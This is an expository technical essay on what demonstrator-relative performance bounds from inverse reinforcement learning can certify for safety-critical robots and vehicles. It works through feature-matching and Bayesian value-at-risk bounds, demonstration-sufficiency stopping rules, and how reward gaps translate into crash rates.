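# What performance guarantees relative to a demonstrator can certify in safety-critical deployment

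## What a guarantee relative to a demonstrator says

In learning from demonstration, engineers record a person or system that can already do a task, called the demonstrator, and train a robot, a vehicle or a piece of medical software on the recordings. A demonstrator-relative bound is a mathematical upper limit on how far the trained system's performance can fall short of either the demonstrator's own performance or the best performance possible given what the demonstrator seems to be trying to achieve. Researchers have proposed such bounds as a measure of safety for machines in hospitals, homes and on the road.

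Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, motivate their version of the idea with a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. The example below uses the same robot and assumes that nurses demonstrate the task.

### Policy, reward and return

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has states (how the patient is lying, how tight the sling is, where the robot's arms are) and actions (move an arm a little, pause, lower). A transition function gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts. For example, raising an arm by two centimetres usually raises the patient by two centimetres, but occasionally makes the sling slip. A starting distribution describes how patients lie when the robot arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if an old back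 injury affects what happens next, the state has to include it.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The policy that comes out of training is the learned policy, and it is the thing that someone wants to certify. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state. Most work in this area builds it from features, such as the load on the patient's spine or the speed of the lift, and gives each feature a weight: $R(s) = w^T\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ the weights. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted, and the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return:

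$$V^{\pi}_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, the value Brown and Niekum use in their main simulated tests, a penalty twenty steps into the lift counts for about 12% as much as the same penalty at the start. Being dropped late in a lift is no milder for the patient, so the choice of $\gamma$ involves a judgement about safety. Using expected return also involves one. If the reward function makes a drop a thousand times as bad as a rough lift, then, ignoring discounting, a robot that lifts every patient roughly has the same expected return as one that lifts gently but drops one patient in a thousand.

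### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

The robot is not given the nurses' reward function. Abbeel and Ng note in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a task like driving, it may be hard to specify exactly how to trade off the various aims. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that opened the subject in machine learning, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. In *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown (2020) contrasts this approach with behavioural cloning, which copies the mapping from states to actions. Brown argues that a cloned policy may fail in new situations because it reproduces the demonstrator's actions without capturing the reasons for them.

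The trouble is that behaviour underdetermines reward. A nurse who pauses with the patient sitting on the edge of the bed may be guarding against dizziness, resting her own back or waiting for a colleague. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a four-state example in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy, and they concluded that the learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. The prior $P(R)$ is the weight that each reward function gets before anyone looks at the demonstrations $D$. The posterior $P(R \mid D)$ is its weight afterwards:

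$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R)\,P(R),\qquad P(D\mid R)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,Q^*_R(s_i,a_i)\right)}{\sum_{b\in A}\exp\left(\beta\,Q^*_R(s_i,b)\right)}$$

The expression on the right is the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded choices if $R$ were what the demonstrator cared about. $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally under $R$. For each recorded choice of action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the fraction compares the nurse's action with every action open to her (the set $A$), and the product runs over all $n$ choices. A reward function gets more weight when the nurse's choices have high value under it relative to the alternatives. This way of turning values into probabilities is the softmax, and a demonstrator who follows it is called Boltzmann-rational.

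The parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliable the demonstrator is (Ramachandran and Amir write $\alpha$, Brown and Niekum $c$). At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, so her choices carry no information. As $\beta$ grows without limit, her probability of making a mistake approaches zero. An invented example shows how strongly $\beta$ affects what we infer from her choices. The nurse can refit the sling or lift at once. Under a reward function that weighs spinal load heavily, refitting is worth 1.0 and lifting at once 0.8; under one that weighs speed heavily, the two values swap. Both reward functions have equal prior weight, and the nurse refits the sling. With $\beta=10$, the posterior probability of the load-heavy reward rises to 88%, and a second refit takes it to 98%. With $\beta=1$, the first refit raises it only to 55%. With $\beta=100$, one refit gives odds of several hundred million to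 one for the load-heavy reward, and one careless choice to lift at once would have given the same odds for the speed-heavy reward. The analyst normally sets $\beta$ by hand, and because it multiplies $Q^*$, its value can be interpreted only once the scale of the reward is fixed.

The likelihood also depends on assumptions about the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assume that she is trying to maximise her total reward and that she chooses the same way throughout, which excludes a nurse who tires towards the end of a shift. In the softmax model her errors are random, and errors that lose more reward are rarer. If she makes the same serious mistake every time, the inferred reward tends to favour that mistake. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this softmax, or Boltzmann-rational, model of the expert, and its method accepts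 a policy when the probability of a shortfall of $\epsilon$ or more is at most $\delta$.

### Better or worse than whom?

The performance gap is the expected return of a reference policy minus that of the learned policy, under the same reward function. Papers use different reference policies, and the choice matters a good deal for interpreting the guarantee.

The early guarantees used the demonstrator's return as the reference. Brown recounts that Abbeel and Ng, and later Syed and Schapire, worked out how many demonstrations their algorithms need for the learned policy's expected return to be within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The idea is that a robot that accumulates about as much spinal load, speed and so on as the nurses do must earn about the same return, whatever the reward weights are.

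Brown and Niekum compare a policy's return with the optimal return under the demonstrator's reward, which is the return of the best possible policy for someone who wants what the nurses want. They call the gap between the two the expected value difference. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a companion to the workshop paper, they also call it the policy loss. They prefer this comparison because it tolerates partial and noisy recordings. It uses the best possible return under each candidate reward function, so the particular states that an imperfect nurse passed through do not set the standard.

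The comparison can also be with a trusted baseline policy, such as the lifting program that came with the robot. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy safe if its true performance is guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline's. Their reason is that someone running a hospital, for example, will not usually let an untested policy replace the current one without such a guarantee. The algorithm in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) likewise adopts a new policy only if it is certified to beat the baseline with high probability, and falls back on the baseline where the learner abstains. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it kept the rate of wrongly certified improvements at or below 5%. Petrik and colleagues assume that the reward is known and the transition probabilities are uncertain, whereas Brown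 and Niekum assume the reverse. Brown and Niekum's bound therefore takes the model of how patients and slings move as given, and a "95%" in it does not cover errors in that model.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) offers two of these references: the gap to the optimum and the percentage improvement over a baseline that might be "known to be safe but suboptimal". Trinh and colleagues also object to stating the gap in raw reward units. Doubling every reward doubles the gap without changing the best policy, so a threshold such as 0.3 has no meaning by itself. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by making the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1. Trinh and colleagues turn the gap into a percentage by dividing it by the difference in value between the optimal policy and one that acts at random.

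The references are not interchangeable, though there is a simple relation between them. Write $V^*$ for the optimal return, $V^D$ for the demonstrator's and $V^L$ for the learned policy's, all under the same reward function. No policy beats the optimum, so $V^D \le V^*$, and hence

$$V^D - V^L \;\le\; V^* - V^L.$$

If the learned policy's gap to the optimum is at most $\epsilon$, its gap to the demonstrator is also at most $\epsilon$, because the demonstrator cannot beat the optimum. This holds for each reward function separately, so if the bound on the gap to the optimum covers only 95% of the plausible reward functions, the bound on the gap to the demonstrator still holds for those. The same reasoning applies to a baseline policy, but the resulting guarantee is weaker than the condition that Petrik and colleagues set, because the learned policy could still be worse than the baseline by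 as much as $\epsilon$.

The converse fails. The gap to the optimum splits into two parts:

$$V^* - V^L = (V^* - V^D) + (V^D - V^L).$$

A bound relative to the demonstrator limits only how far the robot falls short of the demonstrator. Suppose the best possible lifting earns 10, the nurses earn 6 and the robot earns 5.9. The robot is within 0.1 of the nurses but 4.1 short of the optimum. If the nurses are optimal, these two gaps are equal, as Brown and Niekum note. Otherwise, someone has to state how far from optimal the nurses are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds this into the method by attaching a declared level of suboptimality to each demonstrator. If the declared shortfall is at most $\eta$ and the declaration is right, a gap of $\epsilon$ to the demonstrator implies a gap of at most $\epsilon + \eta$ to the optimum.

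The bound against the optimum is the stronger statement on returns, but it is not better in every respect. A robot can come close to the optimum by lifting in a way that no nurse ever has, and the nurses' injury record is then poor evidence about the robot, even if the robot and the nurses have equal returns.

### Safety as a bound, and safety as tolerable risk

Brown and Niekum's workshop paper defines the safety of a policy as "a risk-sensitive confidence bound" on the performance gap between the robot's policy and the best policy for the demonstrator's aims, with both scored by the demonstrator's true reward. Since nobody knows that reward, the bound is computed over the posterior distribution of reward functions. The level $\alpha$, often 0.95, is the share of the posterior for which the gap must stay under the bound, which makes it a value-at-risk bound, a term from finance. The probability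 $1-\delta$ is the confidence that the bound, estimated from a finite number of sampled reward functions, is correct.

Brown and Niekum propose three uses for the definition. A hospital could check the robot's factory program against an experienced person's demonstrations before letting it lift a patient with a particular back injury. If the program fails the check, the robot could use the demonstrations to find a policy with a smaller bound. If that policy also fails, the robot could keep asking for demonstrations until the bound drops below a margin $\epsilon$ set by a human. The proposal is practical, and it has an advantage over simply training on recordings because it gives a stated criterion for when the robot is not yet ready.

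Brown's later dissertation applies the word "safe" to algorithms rather than policies. He calls an algorithm safe if it provides a measure of confidence in the correctness of its output. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), which deals with similar guarantees, states more directly that calling a policy safe describes our belief given the data, not the policy itself. On this usage, a robot can become "safe" because more recordings arrived, even if its hardware and program haven't changed.

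Safety engineers start from harm, which ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For a policy that moves through states, a hazard is a state from which harm can follow, such as a patient half off the bed with one strap of the sling undone. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk (the guide treats "acceptable" as a synonym) is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO/IEC also advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can, because readers tend to take it as a promise of no risk at all. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example. By the same advice,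 "performance bound" is a better label than "safety bound".

The two definitions have little in common. Brown and Niekum's limit is in units of reward, so a slow lift and a broken hip count toward the same sum, whereas an engineer following ISO/IEC identifies each hazard and estimates its risk. The 95% in a value-at-risk bound is a share of plausible reward functions, not the share of lifts that go well. The user of the method sets the margin $\epsilon$, but the level of tolerable risk depends on what society accepts and must take account of vulnerable users, who are the majority in a hospital.

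ISO/IEC do, however, allow an assessor to evaluate a risk by comparison with similar products or systems, and a nurse lifting the same patients is an obvious comparison. An argument that a small performance gap makes the robot's risk tolerable would need roughly three premises: the hospital accepts the risk of the nurses' lifting; the robot's expected return is within $\epsilon$ of theirs, or of the best return under the reward they seem to pursue; and a gap of that size is too small to allow enough extra harm to matter. A demonstrator-relative bound establishes only the second, and only for the prior, the starting positions and the model of lifting used in the calculation.

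## Reading the bound and how it was tested

There are two main ways to bound a learned policy's performance relative to the demonstrator's. One compares how much of each feature the demonstrator and the policy accumulate, and its bound holds for every reward function those features can express. The other infers which reward functions are plausible given the demonstrations and bounds the performance gap for most of them. The two methods need very different amounts of data, and a "95%" guarantee means something different in each.

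### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a policy $\pi$, they collect the expected discounted total of each feature over a run in a vector:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

For the patient-lifting robot, the entries might be the total spinal load, the time taken and the movement of the sling. The weights stay the same throughout a run, so the value of a policy is simply $w^T\mu(\pi)$. If $\mu_D$ and $\mu_L$ are the totals for the nurses and the robot, then

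$$V^D-V^L=w^T(\mu_D-\mu_L)\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|\mu_D-\mu_L\|_2\;\le\;\|\mu_D-\mu_L\|_2.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which says that the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so the length of $w$ is also at most 1. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the weights. If the two vectors of totals are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the robot's expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the nurses', whatever the nurses care about, as long as the features cover it. The argument needs no prior, and the algorithm doesn't have to find the nurses' actual reward function.

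Suppose the robot's totals differ from the nurses' by 0.03 for load, 0.04 for time and 0 for sling movement. The vector of these differences has length 0.05, so the gap is at most 0.05. Brown and Niekum tighten this bound to 0.04, because the worst reward function for the robot puts all its weight on the feature with the largest difference.

To find a policy with matching totals, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a random policy and looks for the weights under which the nurses outscore it by the widest margin. It trains the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection, and repeats the search against the whole collection. It stops when no weights let the nurses outscore every policy in the collection by more than $\epsilon$. Before each lift, the robot picks one of these policies at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. The guarantee applies only to the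 average over this mixture, so one policy in it could be too rough and another too slow. As an alternative, Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person test the policies and choose an acceptable one.

The nurses' true totals are unknown, and the algorithm has to estimate them from recordings. Abbeel and Ng show that, with $k$ features, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of recorded runs $m$ satisfies

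$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With three features, a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.5 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 11,500 lifts. The margin is not very strict, since the highest possible return is 10, and halving the margin would quadruple the number of lifts. The count is so high because the proof uses only the range of the totals and no other information about how they vary from one lift to the next.

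Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that matching works in both directions: the robot will do almost as well as the nurses, but also almost as badly. Their own algorithm requires the engineer to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. It then treats training as a game in which an opponent picks the weights that make the robot look worst relative to the nurses, and the robot picks the policy that does best against such an opponent. The guarantee becomes

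$$V^L\;\ge\;V^D+v^*-\epsilon,$$

where $v^*$, the value of the game, is never negative. If some way of lifting reduces load, time and sling movement all at once, $v^*$ is positive and the robot can beat the nurses. It does so by partly ignoring them. The algorithm even runs with no demonstrations at all, in which case it returns the best policy for the least favourable weights. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adapts a similar method to question answering, where its approach needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

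These guarantees weaken when the features leave something out. Suppose the nurses also watch the patient's face for signs of pain, and no feature records it. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest amount, in any state, by which the true reward differs from the closest weighted sum of the features. Syed and Schapire add $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the error, because the mismatch can recur at every step and affect both policies. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mismatch of 0.1 per step adds 2 to the possible gap, no matter how many lifts are recorded.

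### The value-at-risk bound, step by step

Feature matching ignores a useful source of information, namely the actions that the nurses could have taken and didn't. Brown and Niekum use it through the likelihood. For any given policy, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $N$ reward functions from the posterior. The method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.
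2. For each sampled reward function $R_i$, compute the best possible return and the learned policy's return, and subtract to get the gap $Z_i=V^*_{R_i}-V^L_{R_i}$.
3. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest.
4. Report the $k$-th gap in the sorted list as the bound, where

$$k=\left\lceil N\alpha+z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\right\rceil$$

and $z_{1-\delta}$ is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for 95%.

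Take 1,000 independent samples, $\alpha=0.95$ and 95% confidence. The first term is 950, the second is $1.645\times6.89=11.3$, and after subtracting a half and rounding up, $k=961$. The 950th gap would be the natural estimate of the 95% quantile, but a random sample may happen to contain too few large gaps, so the algorithm moves eleven places up the list to allow for that. (The formula uses a normal approximation. An exact binomial calculation leads to the 962nd gap.)

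With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest gap in the list does not bound the 95% quantile with 95% confidence, because the chance that every sample falls below the quantile, $0.95^N$, is above 5%.

The samples' independence also needs checking, because successive steps of a random walk resemble each other. Brown and Niekum therefore ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which left about 495 samples. If 1,000 stored samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the formula gives the 99th out of 100, or roughly the 990th in the full list. The 961st, which the formula gives for 1,000 independent samples, would then be too low. A reviewer should therefore ask for the effective number of samples as well as the number stored.

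The bound also places no limit on the gaps above it. In the example, 39 sampled reward functions give gaps at least as large as the bound, and the bound would be the same whether those gaps were slightly larger or fifty times larger. Brown and Niekum mention conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst cases, as one possible replacement.

### What each percentage refers to

The letter $\delta$ appears in most of these papers with different meanings, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing two guarantees.

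| Figure | What it is a probability of | What tightens the bound at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\delta$ in Abbeel and Ng | The recorded runs are representative enough for the guarantee to hold | More recorded runs |
| $\alpha$ in Brown and Niekum | A reward function drawn from the posterior gives a gap within the limit | More informative demonstrations |
| $1-\delta$ in Brown and Niekum | The sampled reward functions did not make the reported limit too low | More computing |
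| $1-\delta$ in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | The same as $\alpha$ in the second row | More informative demonstrations |

Suppose the lifting robot comes with a value-at-risk bound of 0.05, with both levels at 95%. Then, accounting only for sampling error, we are 95% confident that at least 95% of the posterior weight lies on reward functions under which the robot's average return is at most 0.05 below the best possible. Accidents and individual lifts affect the bound only through that average return. Running the sampler for another week would reduce the sampling error but give the hospital no new information about the nurses or the robot.

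### Conditions for the bound to hold

The value-at-risk bound has three conditions. First, the analyst needs a model of how the robot and patient move, because step 2 requires the best possible return under every sampled reward function. Feature matching allows a partial check without such a model, because engineers can run the finished robot on a weighted dummy, measure the robot's feature totals and compare them with the nurses'.

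The features must also be adequate. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features and that the robot can translate the demonstrator's states and actions into its own. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, though common. The second is not easy to meet for a lifting robot, because a nurse's hands can feel a patient tense up and a sling attachment may have no sensor for that.

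Finally, the demonstrator's behavior has to fit the likelihood, including the analyst's choice of $\beta$. Feature matching has the advantage here because, when the nurses themselves are the reference, it needs no theory of how they choose their actions.

### Two hundred grid worlds

Brown and Niekum tested their bound in simulation, where they knew the true reward and could calculate the true gap. They generated 200 worlds of 9 by 9 cells, each cell with one of eight types of terrain. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and slips sideways 30% of the time. In each world they drew the eight terrain weights at random, solved for the optimal policy, and recorded demonstrations of that policy, each 100 steps long. They defined accuracy as the proportion of cases in which the bound exceeded the true gap.

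To compare their bound with the older theory, they trained a policy with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and applied both their own method and Syed and Schapire's version of the sample-size formula, turned round to give a bound for a fixed number of demonstrations:

| Bound (95% confidence) | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, $\alpha=0.95$ | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
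| Value-at-risk, $\alpha=0.99$ | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.0 |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to come down to 0.94. This is a large practical improvement, but interpreting it requires knowing the scale of the returns. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights whose absolute values sum to 1, every return in these worlds lies between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. All three figures for the older bound are above 20, so they rule out no possible gap. That bound would need 51 demonstrations to fall below 20.

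The new bound of 0.94 after one demonstration is also fairly large. The eight weights average 0.125 in absolute value, so an agent that spends its whole run on terrain of average weight gains or loses 1.25. The bound allows a shortfall of three-quarters of that amount. After nine demonstrations it allows about a tenth, which is much more useful.

The accuracy of 0.98 is roughly what this experimental design should produce. The prior is uniform over weight vectors whose absolute values sum to 1, and Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same family. The demonstrators were optimal and the reliability parameter was very high, so their behavior matched the likelihood almost exactly. Under these conditions, the true reward is like one more draw from the posterior. The 95% quantile should therefore exceed the true gap in about 95% of worlds, and the upward adjustment for sampling error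 raises this slightly. The experiment is a good check of the sampler and the formulas, because a serious error in either would probably have lowered the accuracy. It doesn't measure how often the bound would hold for a nurse, whose priorities aren't drawn from a uniform distribution.

The accuracy is also an average over worlds. It would still be 0.98 if the bound failed in all of the 2% of worlds with the strangest terrain weights and held in the rest. Even if the bound held in every one of 200 independent worlds, the failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

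Another set of runs is more informative about bad policies. Brown and Niekum made the optimal policy choose a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, every bound except the very conservative one at $\alpha=0.99$ became less accurate as the number of wrong actions rose. With nine, accuracy still tended to fall but stayed above 95%. The argument about calibration does not cover this test, because Brown and Niekum used the true reward to decide which actions were wrong, so the policies were bad in ways the posterior could not anticipate. A hospital that wants to screen out a poor factory program should be cautious about a bound based on one or two recordings.

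### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues turn Brown and Niekum's idea of asking for demonstrations until the bound is small enough into a stopping rule. The rule uses a 95% value-at-risk bound on the percentage form of the gap, or normalised gap:

$$\text{normalised gap}=\frac{V^*_R-V^L_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{rand}}_R}$$

Here $V^{\text{rand}}_R$ is the random policy's return, so an optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed dividing the gap by the optimal return alone, but that measure changes when a constant is added to the reward. Suppose the best policy earns 10, the robot 9 and a random policy 0. Both methods give 10%. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change which policies are better, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it raises the returns to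 20, 19 and 10. The normalised gap is still 10%, while the gap divided by the optimal return falls to 5%.

The normalised gap can also be misleading because random behaviour is a very low standard for dangerous tasks. Suppose the return is minus the number of injuries per lift. The best policy injures one patient in a thousand, and a robot that moves its arms at random injures one in two. A normalised gap of 5% then allows about 25 extra injuries per thousand lifts. Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which are reasonable for comparing algorithms but would need strong justification in a hospital.

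The simulations compared the new stopping rule with two rules of thumb in four domains: a grid world, a simple driving task, a lunar lander, and a task in which a robot has to reach a goal smoothly while avoiding a lava pit. The first rule of thumb stops when the learned policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row, and the second stops when the policy reproduces a set of held-back demonstrations. Each rule received an F1 score, which penalizes both stopping too early and failing to stop when the policy is already good enough. In the grid world and the driving task, the new rule scored close to the maximum of 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-back rule. Across the tests, its F1 scores were significantly better than those of the unchanged-policy rule, but not significantly better than those of the held-back rule.

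F1 gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, but a lifting robot that stops too early can injure a patient, while one that stops too late wastes some of a nurse's time. A hospital should therefore ask for the rate of early stopping separately.

Trinh and colleagues also calculated that, for a threshold of 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's bound would need 1,624,056 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's would need 3,654,126. The two formulas produce exactly these numbers for four features and a discount factor of 0.95 if we enter 0.1 as a gap in raw reward units. The comparison is therefore fair only where the optimal and random policies differ by one unit. If they differ by five, a normalised gap of 0.1 is a raw gap of 0.5, and Abbeel and Ng's figure drops to about 65,000. That is still far more demonstrations than anyone will record, so the older bounds remain impractical.

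The study also had eleven people, recruited on a university campus, use an online interface to teach agents in the grid world and the driving task without knowing which stopping rule was running. With a threshold of 0.3, the new rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid world, compared with 45% for the unchanged-policy rule and 64% for the held-back set. In the driving task, the shares were 25%, 69% and 60%, respectively. These differences were statistically significant. Participants also gave higher average ratings to the policies learned under the new rule (4.31 and 4.15 out of 5), but those differences were not significant.

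The demonstrations came from people and contained some mistakes, but the reward functions were artificial. In the grid world, participants followed a set of weights shown on the screen, and in the driving task they wrote down their own weights for a fixed list of features. The study therefore gives some evidence that the rule works with human demonstrators, but it did not test whether a short list of features can capture what a person cares about.

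### A robot arm, and a guarantee that the process ends

A bound on the average return can hide a bad result from a rare starting state. Brown and colleagues therefore compute a separate value-at-risk bound for each starting state. The robot asks for its next demonstration in the state with the highest bound and stops only when that bound is below the margin. When Trinh and colleagues let the robot choose its demonstrations in the same way, it needed about 13% fewer states. This stopping condition is an improvement for a lifting robot, because good results elsewhere can no longer mask a bad one for a patient lying in an unusual position. However, each state's bound leaves out its own 5% of reward functions, so the share of reward functions under which the robot is within the margin from all starting states at once can be well below 95%.

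Brown and colleagues also tested the method on a robot that learned to place a vase in the centre of a cluttered table and a spoon in a bowl. They bounded the distance between where the robot would put the object and where the demonstrator would want it, rather than the gap in return. The method can bound any loss that depends on a policy and a reward function, and a distance in centimetres is much easier to relate to a hazard than reward units are. Over 100 trials, with 200 random table layouts to measure the error, the 0.95 bound lay above the actual worst placement error and tightened as demonstrations accumulated.

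Brown and colleagues ran that comparison in simulation, generating synthetic demonstrations from reward functions they had written to match the two preferences. This is somewhat more demanding than drawing the true reward from the prior, although the learner still had features suited to both preferences. They then tried the learned weights on a real robot in various layouts, but the accuracy results for the bound come from the simulation.

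*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a proof that a robot that chooses its own questions will, on average, reach the required margin after a finite number of demonstrations. As long as no policy meets the criterion, there is at least one state where an answer from the demonstrator provides some minimum amount of information. Because the initial uncertainty is finite, the robot cannot keep gaining that much information forever. Like the earlier work, the proof assumes that the dynamics and the demonstrator's reliability are known.

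The guaranteed number is too large to be useful for planning. For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, $\beta=4$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5 trillion single-action demonstrations. In simulated grids of that size with two starting cells, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the criterion within 50 demonstrations. That experiment used 16 random worlds, with true rewards again drawn from the prior.

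## Converting a gap in return into an accident rate

An assessor deciding whether to approve a vehicle wants to know how often it will crash, but a performance gap is measured in units of reward. To convert the gap into a crash rate, the assessor needs to know how heavily the reward function weighs crashes and what else the vehicle does differently from the demonstrator.

### The conversion for a weighted sum of features

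Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that one feature counts collisions and has weight $-c$. Let $C^D$ and $C^L$ be the expected discounted number of collisions per trip for the demonstrator and the learned policy. Let $B$ be the learned policy's gain over the demonstrator on all the other features together, after weighting. If the learned policy makes more progress or rides more smoothly, for example, $B$ is positive. The performance gap is then

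$$V^D-V^L=c\,(C^L-C^D)-B,$$

and if the gap is at most $\epsilon$,

$$C^L-C^D\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon+B}{c}.$$

So the number of extra discounted collisions is at most the sum of the gap and any gain on other features, divided by the collision weight. A bound on the gap to the optimum also works, because the gap to the demonstrator is never larger.

With $\epsilon=0.1$, $B=0.05$ and $c=0.5$, the limit is 0.3 extra discounted collisions. If the chance of a collision is the same at every step, multiplying this limit by $1-\gamma$ gives a rate per step. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the rate is 0.03, or about one extra collision every 33 steps. If a step lasts a second, that is nearly two extra collisions a minute.

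$B$ is fairly easy to measure because a vehicle makes progress on every trip, so a modest number of test drives is enough. The collision weight $c$ is harder to determine because nobody knows the demonstrator's weights, and the limit on collisions grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero. A value-at-risk bound covers many reward functions with different collision weights, so the same $\epsilon$ allows a different number of collisions under each.

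### Progress can pay for collisions

Suppose progress has weight 0.2 and a collision has weight −0.8. The demonstrator has a discounted progress total of 6 and no collisions, so it scores $0.2\times6=1.2$. The learned policy has a discounted progress total of 10 and one discounted collision, so it scores $2.0-0.8=1.2$. The formula, with $\epsilon=0$ and $B=0.8$, therefore allows exactly one extra collision. If no policy can score above 1.2 in this traffic, both policies are optimal, and a bound against the optimum would not distinguish them either.

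Raising the collision weight gives only limited protection. With a discount factor of 0.9 and features between 0 and 1, each feature's discounted total is at most 10. If collisions carry 99% of the weight, the other features can still contribute up to 0.1 to the return, which in the worst case is enough to offset a collision in about 1% of steps.

Reward functions that give up safety for this little progress are common in research on driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions in enough detail to calculate how each would rank different outcomes. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return. The weights in the example above do the same if we ignore discounting, as Knox and colleagues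 do. Half of a trip worth 10 units of progress adds 1.0 and the crash subtracts 0.8, for a total of 0.2, compared with zero for the parked car.

They then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally under each reward function. Under all nine, driving scored at least as well as staying parked even at their rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The same calculation gives the collision penalty needed for a chosen crash rate. If driving should stop being worthwhile above one crash per 100,000 successful trips, and each successful trip earns 2, the penalty has to be about 200,000, a million times the weight on progress.

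These nine reward functions show that a reward function can look sensible, and even train a policy that drives tolerably, with a collision weight that is wrong by several orders of magnitude. People wrote all nine by hand, one of them for a racing game, so they are not evidence about rewards inferred from careful drivers.

### Ten per cent of random driving

The normalised gap of Trinh and colleagues, which is 1 for a random policy, can also be converted into a crash rate. Suppose that only crashes affect the return, that the best policy never crashes, and that a random policy crashes on every trip. Without discounting, the normalised gap is then the share of trips that end in a crash. A threshold of 0.1, the strictest they tested, allows one crash in every ten trips.

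An assessor could ask for 0.00001 instead, or one crash per 100,000 trips. In a small grid world the bound might get that low, because a single policy can be exactly optimal under nearly all the sampled reward functions. On a 5-by-5 grid, the bounds that Trinh and colleagues computed came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. On a road, the same calculation would need a traffic model whose crash probabilities are correct to about one in 100,000, because otherwise a bound of 0.00001 would mostly describe the simulator.

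### Crashes late in a trip

With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash 50 steps ahead has about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. A limit on discounted collisions therefore restricts early collisions but does little to prevent late ones.

Discounting can also distort the normalised gap. Suppose the random vehicle crashes at step 5 of every trip, for a discounted total of 0.59, and the learned policy crashes at step 50 of every trip, for a total of 0.005. The learned policy's normalised gap is then about 0.009, well below the threshold of 0.1, even though it never completes a trip.

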